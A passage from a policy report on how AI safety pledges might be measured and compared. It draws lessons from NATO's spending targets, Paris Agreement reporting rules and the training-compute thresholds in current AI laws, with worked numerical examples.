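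La Moncloa's *Spain in NATO* (2026), a Spanish government report, also ranks Spain seventh by total defence spending, fourth by growth since 2020 and first by the share of its defence budget that goes to peacekeeping missions. These rankings may be accurate, but none of them uses the figure Spain declined to pledge. Governments free to choose their own units for AI safety could likewise report only the measures that favour them.

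The best defence of NATO's 2% guideline is that everyone could understand it. Techau criticised the guideline but called it indispensable, because it reduced a complex question to a number that a politician or journalist could use. In 2011 one of NATO's research centres assessed 13 measures, including how many forces a country could deploy and sustain, and the alliance has used the resulting index every year since. The index is more informative than the 2% figure, but NATO keeps the results secret because no member wants to risk public embarrassment. This suggests that governments might also resist a detailed public scorecard of AI safety, even if they tolerated being shamed over a cruder measure.

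Christie adds that critics misread the guideline's purpose. He regards it as a measure of national effort, showing whether a government will give up other things for the common defence. On that reading, a poor country that spends 2% has done its share even if it can afford only a few aircraft. This is a reasonable answer on fairness, but it doesn't help anyone judge adequacy.

*NATO's 5% Pledge*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, observes that nobody judges education on budgets alone, since there are also results such as PISA scores, which compare pupils' attainment across countries. Defence has no equivalent measure. It exists to prevent a war that may never come, so a peaceful year is weak evidence that the army is effective.

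### What a quiet decade proves

AI catastrophes present the same difficulty. Suppose a country has a constant chance *p* of causing one each year, independent of other years. The probability of *n* years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, the probability of ten years without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A government running this risk would therefore probably have no catastrophe in a decade and could claim that its policy had worked.

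Now suppose a more careful neighbour has cut its yearly chance of a catastrophe to 0.5%, which gives it about a 95% chance of avoiding one for ten years. If the two countries' risks are independent, there is a 78% chance (0.82 × 0.95) that both get through the decade without a catastrophe. Their records would then be identical, even though one country was four times as dangerous as the other.

An observer could try to estimate a country's yearly risk from its record. If she initially thought 2% and 0.5% were equally likely, ten years without an incident should raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 54%. If the yearly risk were 2%, a run of years without an incident would have to last 149 years before its probability fell below 5%.

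Real conditions are worse than this because the risk is not constant. Ten years without a disaster while models are weak are little evidence that the next year, with a much stronger model, will be safe. A disaster also doesn't prove that a government was careless, since even the careful neighbour has about a 5% chance of at least one in ten years.

A pledge to keep the yearly chance of a bad outcome below 1 in 1,000 would not penalize a state for bad luck, but no one can currently measure that chance. Miotti's proposal to keep extinction risk below an acceptable threshold has the same problem, and people also disagree about what is acceptable.

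A more promising option is to pledge an intermediate result, something short of catastrophe that can be observed often. A state could promise, for example, that by the end of 2028 skilled testers given 40 hours will be unable to extract instructions for a biological weapon from any model on sale in the country. Testers would discover a failure within a week. Developers might learn to pass the particular test without making their models much safer, but the test would still be a more direct measure of the danger than a budget. Counting minor incidents is less attractive, since a government could improve its score by not looking for them.

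### Obligations of conduct and of result

Lawyers draw a related distinction between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. A party with an obligation of result must achieve a stated result, and failure is normally a breach however hard it tried. For example, a builder who promises a house by June must deliver it by then. An obligation of conduct requires a proper effort, so failure alone is not a breach. A surgeon usually owes only competent care, so she isn't in breach just because a patient dies. For states, the usual standard of conduct is due diligence, which means taking the reasonable steps open to a government in its position.

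The distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is different from the one between inputs, processes and outcomes. A state that pledges to "publish every test report within 60 days" takes on an obligation of result, even though the pledge concerns a procedure, because the reports either appear on time or they don't. A pledge to "do our best to prevent AI disasters" concerns an outcome but creates only an obligation of conduct.

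NATO's targets are not legally binding, and JURIST (2025) notes that Canada, Belgium and others repeatedly missed them without legal sanction. But as with the summit declarations, the wording affects what a critic has to prove. Most of the Wales pledge committed members only to aim to do things, so a country that stayed at 1.3% could say it was aiming. Under one line, however, members below 2% were to "halt any decline in defence expenditure", without the words "aim to". When Belgium's defence minister announced a few months later that spending would fall to around 0.5% of GDP by 2019, observers could see at once that this was incompatible with the pledge.

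A sensible rule for AI pledges is for governments to pledge results on things they control, such as budgets, staff and the publication of reports. For disasters, they would pledge conduct, meaning the steps they will take to prevent them, because they can't guarantee that they will prevent every one.

### Pairing an input with a procedure

Since money says little about what it buys, and a procedure can be an empty formality without money, a state could pledge both. For example: "We will give our safety institute £40 million a year. From July 2027 it will test every frontier model before release here, and each January it will publish the number tested." (What counts as the same test in two countries is a large question of its own.)

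Readers need both the budget and the number of models tested to see how much the institute can spend on each model. If it tests ten models in a year, it can spend at most £4 million on each. If it tests forty on the same budget, the limit falls to £1 million, and a journalist can ask whether the tests have become superficial.

NATO's experience favours this approach. Christie points out that the 2% and 20% guidelines together implied spending at least 0.4% of GDP on equipment and research, which made it harder to reach the 2% target through salaries and pensions alone. CSIS finds that the average share of defence spending going to equipment rose from 13% in 2014 to nearly 32% in 2025. In 2017 the allies also agreed to prepare national plans covering cash, capabilities and contributions to missions. Techau also complained that a ten-year deadline let governments leave the painful part to their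 successors, a problem addressed by the annual plans required since the Hague summit.

Mixed pledges are harder to rank, however. If one country pledges £60 million and five tests, and another pledges £30 million and twelve tests, the first is ahead on money but behind on testing. Any overall ranking depends on how many pounds a test is worth. Governments can also accept one half of a mixed pledge and refuse the other, as Spain did.

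A mixed pledge, covering both funding and testing, is probably the best choice for a government that wants others to be able to check its work. A pure input pledge is easier to compare, but it would give a country credit for spending £40 million on conferences. The testing half of a mixed pledge would need frequent revision. NATO can wait until 2029 to review a commitment it made in 2025, but AI tests left unrevised for four years might measure very little.

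## How does the Paris Agreement compare climate pledges of different kinds?

Parties to the Paris Agreement choose both the form and the size of their climate pledges, whereas NATO members all set their targets as percentages of GDP. The Paris parties have therefore long had to compare promises made in different terms, as countries making AI pledges would, and they spent years writing rules for doing so. These rules make most climate pledges understandable and let analysts estimate a total, but they do not establish which country is trying hardest.

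### Five kinds of climate pledge

Most pledges take one or more of these forms:

- **Absolute cut:** emissions will fall by a set percentage from a past year's level. The European Union promised to be at least 55% below its 1990 level by 2030.
- **Cut below business as usual:** emissions will be lower than a projection of what would happen without the pledge. In 2023 Turkey promised to be 41% below its projection for 2030.
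- **Intensity cut:** emissions per unit of GDP will fall. India promised in 2022 to cut its intensity by 45% between 2005 and 2030.
- **Peaking year:** emissions will stop rising by a certain date. China promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030.
- **Policies and measures:** the government will do particular things, such as building wind farms, without promising any level of emissions.

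The headline percentages can mislead. Turkey's 41% target allowed it to emit about 695 million tonnes in 2030, a third more than in 2020, even though the percentage sounds nearly as demanding as the European target.

One country can also use several forms at once. China's 2021 pledge combined the peaking year with a cut in carbon intensity, a share of energy from non-fossil sources, an amount of wind and solar capacity, and an increase in forest volume, measured in cubic metres.

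UNFCCC (2024), the UN secretariat that administers the agreement, found that a growing number of parties had moved to absolute cuts, and that 81% of parties had targets for all or almost all of their economies. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) covers the first 64 parties to submit a new round of pledges. Of these, 89% had economy-wide targets, up from 81% in their previous pledges.

### Converting pledges into tonnes

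Suppose States D, E and F each emitted 100 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, and each makes a pledge for 2035.

- D will emit 30% less than in 2025: 100 × 0.7 = 70 million tonnes.
- E will emit 30% less than its projection of 150 million tonnes: 150 × 0.7 = 105 million tonnes.
- F will cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 40%. If its economy grows by 60%, it will emit 100 × 1.6 × 0.6 = 96 million tonnes.

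D and E can both announce a 30% cut, though E's emissions will rise. F's emissions depend on how much its economy grows. If it grows by 80% instead of 60%, F can emit 108 million tonnes and still keep its promise. F will emit less than E if its economy grows by less than 75%, and more if it grows faster.

The total is uncertain for the same reason. Together the three states emitted 300 million tonnes in 2025. In 2035 they would emit 271 million if F grows by 60% and 283 million if it grows by 80%, so their combined cut would be 10% or 6%.

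The other two kinds of pledge are harder to convert. A peaking year sets when emissions will be highest but not how high, so a country that peaks at 110 million tonnes and one that peaks at 160 million can both keep the same promise. For a policy, analysts have to estimate what emissions would have been without it. Ten gigawatts of solar panels running at 20% of capacity generate about 17.5 terawatt-hours a year. That saves roughly 17 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if it replaces coal power and 7 million if it replaces gas, but nothing if it only meets new demand.

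### What a state must explain about its pledge

Parties adopted the main rules for describing climate pledges in December 2018, in Decision 4/CMA.1, published as UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018). The decision requires information under seven headings. State E might fill them in like this:

| Heading | State E's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Reference point | 100 million tonnes in 2025, and a projected 150 million in 2035 |
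| Time frame | January 2026 to December 2035, with a target for the final year only |
| Scope and coverage | Carbon dioxide and methane from energy, industry and waste |
| Planning process | The environment ministry consulted provinces and businesses |
| Assumptions and methods | The economy will grow by 90%; standard scientific methods for estimating emissions |
| Why the pledge is fair and ambitious | E is poor and has emitted little in the past |
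| Contribution to the agreement's goal | Emissions will peak by 2035 and reach net zero by 2060 |

These details, including the time frame, affect how much a pledge limits emissions. If D's emissions fall steadily from 100 million tonnes a year to 70 million, D will emit 835 million tonnes over the ten years. If they stay at 100 million through 2034 and then drop to 70 million, it will emit 970 million. D meets its single-year target either way, but it emits 135 million tonnes more on the second path.

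The decision also contains accounting rules:

- **Common metrics:** states must convert different gases into one unit using methods that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has assessed.
- **Consistent baselines:** states must keep the same definitions, data sources and methods from the pledge to the final report. Technical changes to the reference point should reflect either new inventory data or better accuracy, and states have to disclose them.
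- **Exclusions:** states must explain why they have left out any category of emissions. E would have to explain why its pledge omits farming.
- **Continued inclusion:** once a state has included a source of emissions, it should keep including it. E could not drop waste because its landfills were doing badly.
- **No double counting:** two states can't both take credit for the same cut, for instance when one has paid for it in the other's territory.

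Without the rule on baselines, E could raise its projection from 150 million to 170 million tonnes halfway through. Its "30% cut" would then allow 119 million tonnes instead of 105 million.

But the rules have gaps. Parties must provide the information "as applicable", and World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, notes that each party decides what applies. Parties need only "strive" to cover every category. The decision also postponed further guidance on the features a pledge should have. It restates that developed countries should adopt economy-wide absolute targets, but only encourages developing countries to move towards economy-wide targets over time.

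A state can also change its baseline when it makes a new pledge. According to the UNFCCC's *2022 NDC Synthesis Report* (2022), 84% of the parties with new or updated pledges had changed the basis of their targets, such as the reference point or the business-as-usual projection. The secretariat considers these pledges better as a result, but the changes significantly altered some countries' estimated emissions for 2025 and 2030.

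UNFCCC (2024) reports that 95% of parties supplied the required information. The pledges are less consistent in which gases they cover. Every party's pledge includes carbon dioxide and 91% include methane, but only 26% include nitrogen trifluoride, a potent greenhouse gas used in making electronics.

### How states report progress

A companion decision, 18/CMA.1, governs what states report afterwards. Each party is supposed to submit a biennial transparency report, using standard tables that the parties agreed in Glasgow in 2021. The report includes an inventory of the country's emissions in tonnes, whatever form its pledge takes. Inventories count emissions in the country where they occur, even if the goods produced are exported. The report also tracks progress on the pledge, using indicators that the state selects. These have to be relevant to the pledge but can be almost anything, including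 tonnes, emissions per unit of GDP, the share of energy from renewable sources or hectares of new forest.

For each indicator, the state reports a starting value and the latest figures, and compares them. Suppose F's economy was worth £200 billion in 2025, so it emitted 500 tonnes per £1 million of GDP. It has pledged to reach 300 tonnes. By 2028 its economy has grown to £220 billion and its emissions to 104.5 million tonnes, which is 475 tonnes per £1 million. F can truthfully report that it is an eighth of the way to its target, although its inventory will show that its emissions have risen by 4.5%.

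Readers need both the indicator, which shows whether F is keeping its pledge, and the inventory, which shows whether its emissions are falling.

The first round of reports, due by the end of 2024, showed how slow such a system can be. PATPA, a partnership that helps countries with climate reporting, says 86 parties met the deadline, fewer than half. By October 2026 the number had risen to 137, covering about 85% of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). The first round covers 2020 to 2022, so the data were old by then. That delay is tolerable for power stations that last forty years, but a report on AI testing would be nearly useless four years late.

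According to Sustainability Magazine's *COP30*, the reports showed that 50 countries, responsible for well over half of global emissions, had made initial progress towards their 2030 targets. This progress is measured against each country's own pledge, so a country like F can count as making progress even though its emissions are still rising.

### Nobody ranks the effort

The sixth heading in Decision 4/CMA.1 is the only one about fairness, and under it each state judges its own pledge. Large emitters can cite poverty, population or dependence on heavy industry, and small emitters can cite their low emissions. These can all be reasonable considerations, but nobody is responsible for weighing them against each other.

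Technical experts review the biennial reports, but Decision 18/CMA.1 forbids them to judge whether a pledge is adequate or whether the state chose appropriate indicators. World Resources Institute points out that the global stocktake, a review of collective progress every five years, does not assess individual countries. The agreement's compliance committee must take up a case when a party submits no pledge, but not when a party submits a weak one.

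So many countries joined partly because of these limits. The limits also leave outsiders to compare countries' efforts, and economists have tried to work out how. In *Alternative Metrics for Comparing Domestic Climate Change Mitigation Efforts* (2016), Joseph Aldy and William Pizer looked for measures that were comprehensive, replicable from available data, and applicable to all countries. Their candidates included emissions levels, carbon and energy prices, and the cost of cutting emissions. No single measure met all three criteria well, so they recommended using several together.

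D, E and F show why one measure isn't enough. Suppose D's economy will grow by 20% and its old coal plants are closing anyway, so it would emit 75 million tonnes in 2035 without a pledge. Suppose F's economy will grow by 60% and it would emit 130 million tonnes without a pledge. E's figures are the ones it gave above. The last row gives invented costs for the most expensive tonne each state must cut.

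| Measure | D | E | F | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change from 2025 emissions | −30% | +5% | −4% | D, F, E |
| Cut below what would have happened anyway | 7% | 30% | 26% | E, F, D |
| Cut in emissions per unit of GDP | 42% | 45% | 40% | E, D, F |
| Cost of the last tonne cut | £100 | £10 | £20 | D, F, E |

D comes first on two measures and E on the other two. F comes last on intensity, the measure it chose for its own pledge.

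The choice of base year can also reverse the ranking of real pledges. For 2020, the European Union promised emissions 20% below 1990 levels, and the United States promised about 17% below 2005 levels. Each had picked the base year that made its own cut look larger. The American target was only about 4% below 1990 levels, because American emissions had grown between 1990 and 2005. The European target was about 14% below 2005 levels, a slightly smaller cut than the American one.

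In *Economic tools to promote transparency and comparability in the Paris Agreement* (2016), Aldy, Pizer and colleagues later ran the Paris pledges through four computer models of the economy and climate. Wealthier countries had generally promised larger and costlier cuts. The cost of cutting the last tonne of emissions varied about a hundredfold between countries and rose almost in proportion to income. Total costs followed a more complicated pattern because climate policy also changes the prices of traded goods. An oil exporter, for example, can lose a lot of money when other countries burn less oil, even if its own pledge is undemanding.

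Publishing several measures is sensible because it stops governments from showing only the one that flatters them. But this approach depends on modelling, since nobody can observe what D would have emitted without its pledge. A government that dislikes its position in the table can always dispute the estimate.

### Where tonnes fall short

These comparisons all assume that a tonne of emissions in one pledge is equivalent to a tonne in another. That is nearly true for carbon dioxide from burning fuel, but less true for other gases, forests and projections.

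Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down within a couple of decades, so the conversion rate between them depends on the period chosen. Parties must use the IPCC's hundred-year values, which count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over twenty years it would count as 84. Suppose one country cuts a million tonnes of methane and another cuts 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The second has done more on the hundred-year values (40 million against 28 million), but the first has done about twice as much on the twenty-year values. Science can't settle which period to use, because that depends on a value judgement about how much weight the next twenty years should get.

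Pledges that include land use are even harder to compare, because forests absorb carbon dioxide and governments want credit for it. Countries count much of what their managed forests absorb, including growth that would have happened without human help, while scientists' global models treat much of that growth as natural. Grassi and colleagues, in *Reconciling global-model estimates and country reporting of anthropogenic forest CO₂ sinks* (2018), found that the two approaches differed by about 4 billion tonnes a year. Including land use also changes the headline total. Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025) describes an official estimate that emissions in 2035 would be about 12% below 2019 levels with land use included and about 7% below without it.

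Some pledges use a baseline that doesn't exist yet. In 2025 China promised to cut its emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak by 2035, without specifying what the peak would be. If the peak is 10% higher than analysts expect, the target level of emissions for 2035 will be 10% higher too.

#### How much the uncertainty matters

*Understanding the origin of Paris Agreement emission uncertainties* (Rogelj et al., 2017) found that emissions in 2030 could be anywhere from 47 to 63 billion tonnes, depending on how the first round of pledges was interpreted. That 16-billion-tonne range was larger than China's annual emissions at the time. Clearer rules on energy accounting could have removed some of it, but much of the rest came from legitimate political choices about how to express a pledge. The study predates the 2018 rules, so the range for current pledges may be narrower.

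The official estimate of the pledges' combined effect still changes. In October 2026 the UN estimated that current pledges would leave 2035 emissions 6% below their 2019 level, or 9% below with the conditional parts, which often depend on foreign money. Its estimate a year earlier had been 10%. The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026) gives two reasons for the change: the UN had previously used modelling to fill in for missing pledges, and the United States has since left the agreement. Neither reason implies that the remaining countries weakened their pledges.

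Even so, tonnes are precise enough to show that the pledges are inadequate, because the shortfall is so large. According to the same report, emissions would have to fall by 37% to keep warming below 2 degrees, and by 60% to limit it to 1.5. The pledges fall far short of both, whether they amount to cuts of 6%, 9% or 12%. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, similarly projects 2.6 degrees of warming if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets.

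### Which rules would work without tonnes?

The rule on common metrics and any estimate of the total require a physical unit. AI safety has no such unit and no agreed goal to compare a total with, so this part of the Paris system cannot work for AI safety pledges.

Most of the other rules would work for almost any pledge. Suppose a government promises that its safety institute will test every frontier model released in the country. It could report that the institute tested four of nine such models last year, give the start and end dates of the pledge, and define "frontier" and "test". If it left out models that companies use only internally, it would have to explain why. Once it included openly released models, it would have to keep including them. To apply the rule against double counting, countries would need to agree on how to decide which of them gets credit for a test, but they would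 not need a physical unit.

The rule on consistent baselines would be especially useful. Without it, the government could raise its compute threshold so that only five models counted as frontier, and then test all five. Its score would jump from 44% to 100% after one extra test. AI definitions have to change as the technology does, more often than climate definitions, so banning changes would be a mistake. It would be better to require reporting under both the old and new definitions for a year, so that readers could see that the institute had tested five of nine models under the old one.

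The inventory is harder to copy, but it may be the most valuable part. A country that pledges only to plant trees must still disclose its emissions. An AI agreement could similarly require every government, even one that had pledged only money, to publish the same basic facts: how many frontier models developers had released in the country, how many the government had tested, how many incident reports it had received, and how much it had spent on safety.

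## Can training compute do for AI what tonnes do for emissions?

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the closest thing AI governance has to a tonne. Regulators usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). The recent summit texts give no figures for compute, but several laws do, so a government that wanted a number for its pledge could take one from those laws.

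*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why regulators like to measure training compute. It is easy to calculate. Developers can estimate it before there is a model to test, because they have to plan how much hardware they need. Outsiders can also verify it, since a company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without revealing anything about the model.

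### Estimating a model's training compute

A language model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and it learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer multiplies and adds roughly once per parameter to make a prediction, and then does about twice as much work to calculate how the parameters should change. That makes about six operations per parameter per token:

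C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For those, N should be that fraction.)

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both this formula and a hardware-based method, in which developers multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days at 40% of their peak of 989 trillion operations a second. The total is 10,000 × 2,592,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector with access to the data centre's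 records could reach almost the same answer without knowing anything about the model.

Those chips would draw around 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is hard to hide from a power company. But electricity use alone doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or answering a large number of customers' questions. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, discusses how hard it is to verify training runs, including undeclared ones.

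The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are within 30% of the true figure in the developer's best judgement. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 30% error is equivalent to only about ten weeks of growth.

Adding up training compute is much less informative than adding up tonnes of emissions. Ten models trained with 10²⁵ operations each use as much compute as one model trained with 10²⁶, but they are not equally dangerous, because the larger model may be able to do things that none of the smaller ones can. A country's total training compute is therefore a poor measure of the risk it creates, and lawmakers have instead set thresholds for individual models.

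### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Four laws have one:

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | What counts | Revenue test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 | 10²⁵ | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Pre-training, fine-tuning and some synthetic data | None |
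| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports; large developers must also publish a safety framework | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Over $500 million for the extra duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | A published safety framework and incident reports | Much the same as California | Over $500 million |
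| South Korea's AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Risk assessment and reduction, and a system for monitoring incidents | Cumulative training compute | None for these duties |

In Europe, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. It can then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

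The EU uses a lower threshold, 10²³ floating-point operations, to help identify general-purpose models. Their developers have lighter duties, such as providing documentation and having a copyright policy. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not defer the duties on general-purpose models.

The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. California then adopted the figure in SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. South Korea set its figure in an enforcement decree, which also bases duties on how advanced a system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights.

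#### Which operations count

The same model can have a different training compute total in each jurisdiction. The Commission's guidelines on what to count are the most detailed. Under them, a developer that generates 100 practice answers with an AI model and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, unless the data are public. It need not count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a larger model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one (distillation).

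Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts compute from the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a company takes an openly available model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵. In California the result is a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The EU probably wouldn't treat the company as the model's provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says that a company modifying someone else's model is assumed to become its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, and this company used 22%.

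Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run in which a model acquires its general abilities. They argued that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model), and that remeasuring the total after every adjustment was impractical. This was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A rule that excludes it could now leave out a large part of the total.

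Operations can also differ in how precise their numbers are, and chips perform less precise operations more quickly. The Commission counts all operations equally. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would compare the plain count with the count converted to a standard 16-bit format and use whichever is higher.

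### Why a lower number isn't always stricter

Suppose State G requires developers to notify the government of every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and State H requires independent testing of every model trained with more than 10²⁶. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to notify G but would have no obligations in H. If the model used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would also have to undergo months of testing in H. G's pledge covers more models, but H's requires more for each model it covers, so the thresholds alone can't show which state has promised more.

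Revenue tests complicate this further. A start-up that raises $2 billion from investors could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations before selling anything. It would face the full duties in Europe. In California it would have to publish a transparency report, but not the safety framework required of large developers, because its revenue would be below $500 million.

Comparing a threshold that triggers duties with a cap that forbids training above a limit by their numbers alone would be a serious mistake. Under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a developer may train a model with 10²⁷ operations if it fulfils its duties. A cap of 10²⁶ would forbid that model, so the cap is far more restrictive even though its number is ten times higher.

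Draft treaties tend to set much lower thresholds than the laws. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Some proposals have several tiers. One would reserve training above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

The lowest proposed threshold, 10²¹ operations, from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would cover far more than frontier models. The Commission's guidelines describe a language model with only 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10²³ operations to train, 130 times that threshold.

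The treaty draft on the book's website contains a cap and a trigger. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model above 10²³. States would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance, and could go ahead if the new international agency had not responded within 30 days. The draft describes its numbers as guesses.

They would also place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. Sixteen of those chips, at 40% of peak speed, would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. To break the cap in a reasonable time, a developer would therefore have to use a cluster that inspectors should already be watching, or hide one. This connection to hardware is the best argument for stating a cap in compute. A cap on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what the drafters care about, but a developer might not discover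 that it had broken such a cap until after it had trained the model.

### Algorithmic progress changes what the number means

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 will trap roughly as much heat as a tonne emitted today. But 10²⁶ training operations will produce a more capable model in 2030 than they would today, because researchers keep finding better training methods and data. Published estimates suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

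The range is wide partly because researchers measure different things. Some measure how well models predict text, while others measure how quickly smaller models catch up with larger ones on benchmarks. Catching up is easier when developers can learn from a stronger model's outputs.

If a capability takes C₀ operations today and methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, it will take C₀ ÷ *g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today:

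| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time until it needs only 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

A pledge to test every model above 10²⁶ would therefore weaken every year, even if its wording stayed the same. At the lowest rate, a developer could reproduce a model that is at the threshold today after two years with a ninth of the compute, and would not have to submit it for testing. At a sixfold annual rate, it would need a thirty-sixth, which is also below the European threshold. Climate negotiators don't have quite the same problem, because the conversion rate between methane and carbon dioxide, though disputed, doesn't fall by two-thirds every year.

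#### Should the threshold go up or down?

In Europe, the pressure has been to raise the threshold rather than lower it. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. A Commission note listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April the Commission had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

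Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If a government wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability, the threshold should fall as methods improve. If it wants to examine only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Starting from 10²⁶, the first kind of threshold would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years if algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. The second would rise to 1.6 × 10²⁷ over the same period if the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, making it 144 times as high as the first.

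The AI Act mostly uses a moving standard. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced models", and the Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. Raising the European compute threshold would fit that definition. But regulators would then automatically examine fewer models of any given ability, so critics could fairly call it a weaker pledge.

Heim and Koessler give reasons for both raising and lowering the compute threshold. Better methods make small runs more dangerous, but they also bring poorly funded developers within the rules, and experience may show that some models above the threshold are harmless. Society can also adapt. For example, a model that can find flaws in hospital software is less worrying once hospitals have used similar models to fix them.

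### Distillation and compute at the time of use

Some ways of making a model more capable add little to its training total. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it to teach a smaller one that it sells in Europe. Generating the training data takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and training the smaller model takes 5 × 10²⁴. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's total is 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model trained with twenty times that amount.

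If the larger model's training counted in full toward a distilled model, a tiny model trained only to sort emails would be assigned its teacher's 2 × 10²⁶ operations and classed as a frontier model. A better solution is to cover distilled models separately. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did this for models distilled from a frontier model, if their own compute cost more than $5 million.

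Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it generate more tokens. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations on an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it generates a million tokens of reasoning to solve a harder problem, it uses a thousand times as many operations, but its training compute stays the same.

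Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should include inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model. Including it would be awkward because the amount depends on what customers ask and how much they pay. A developer would know the training total before release, but could only guess how long people would later run the model. A threshold could instead cover the most compute that a developer lets its model use on one task, though this would not help with models that people can download and run themselves.

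### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler call compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as an initial filter to decide which models regulators should examine more closely. More precise tests would then determine what safeguards each model needs. They wrote partly in response to Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who argued in 2024 that compute was a questionable proxy and that thresholds could soon become obsolete. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly treats compute as a less direct proxy for risk than capabilities, and warns against using it directly for high-stakes decisions.

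A filter can tolerate mistakes, because if it catches a harmless model, the developer just has to run some unnecessary tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden is small because only a few companies can conduct frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That is plausible for a threshold near the frontier, but much less plausible for the European threshold if tens of models are about to cross it.

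Missing a dangerous model is worse. California's legislature conceded in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it might then need to legislate again. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, which is a sensible safeguard against this if it learns about them in time.

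The argument that compute works as a filter is a good defence of compute thresholds in law, but it doesn't make compute a good unit for comparing pledges. A threshold determines which models a government will examine, but not how carefully. Two states with identical thresholds could have very different pledges if one runs a month of tests and the other only files a form.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

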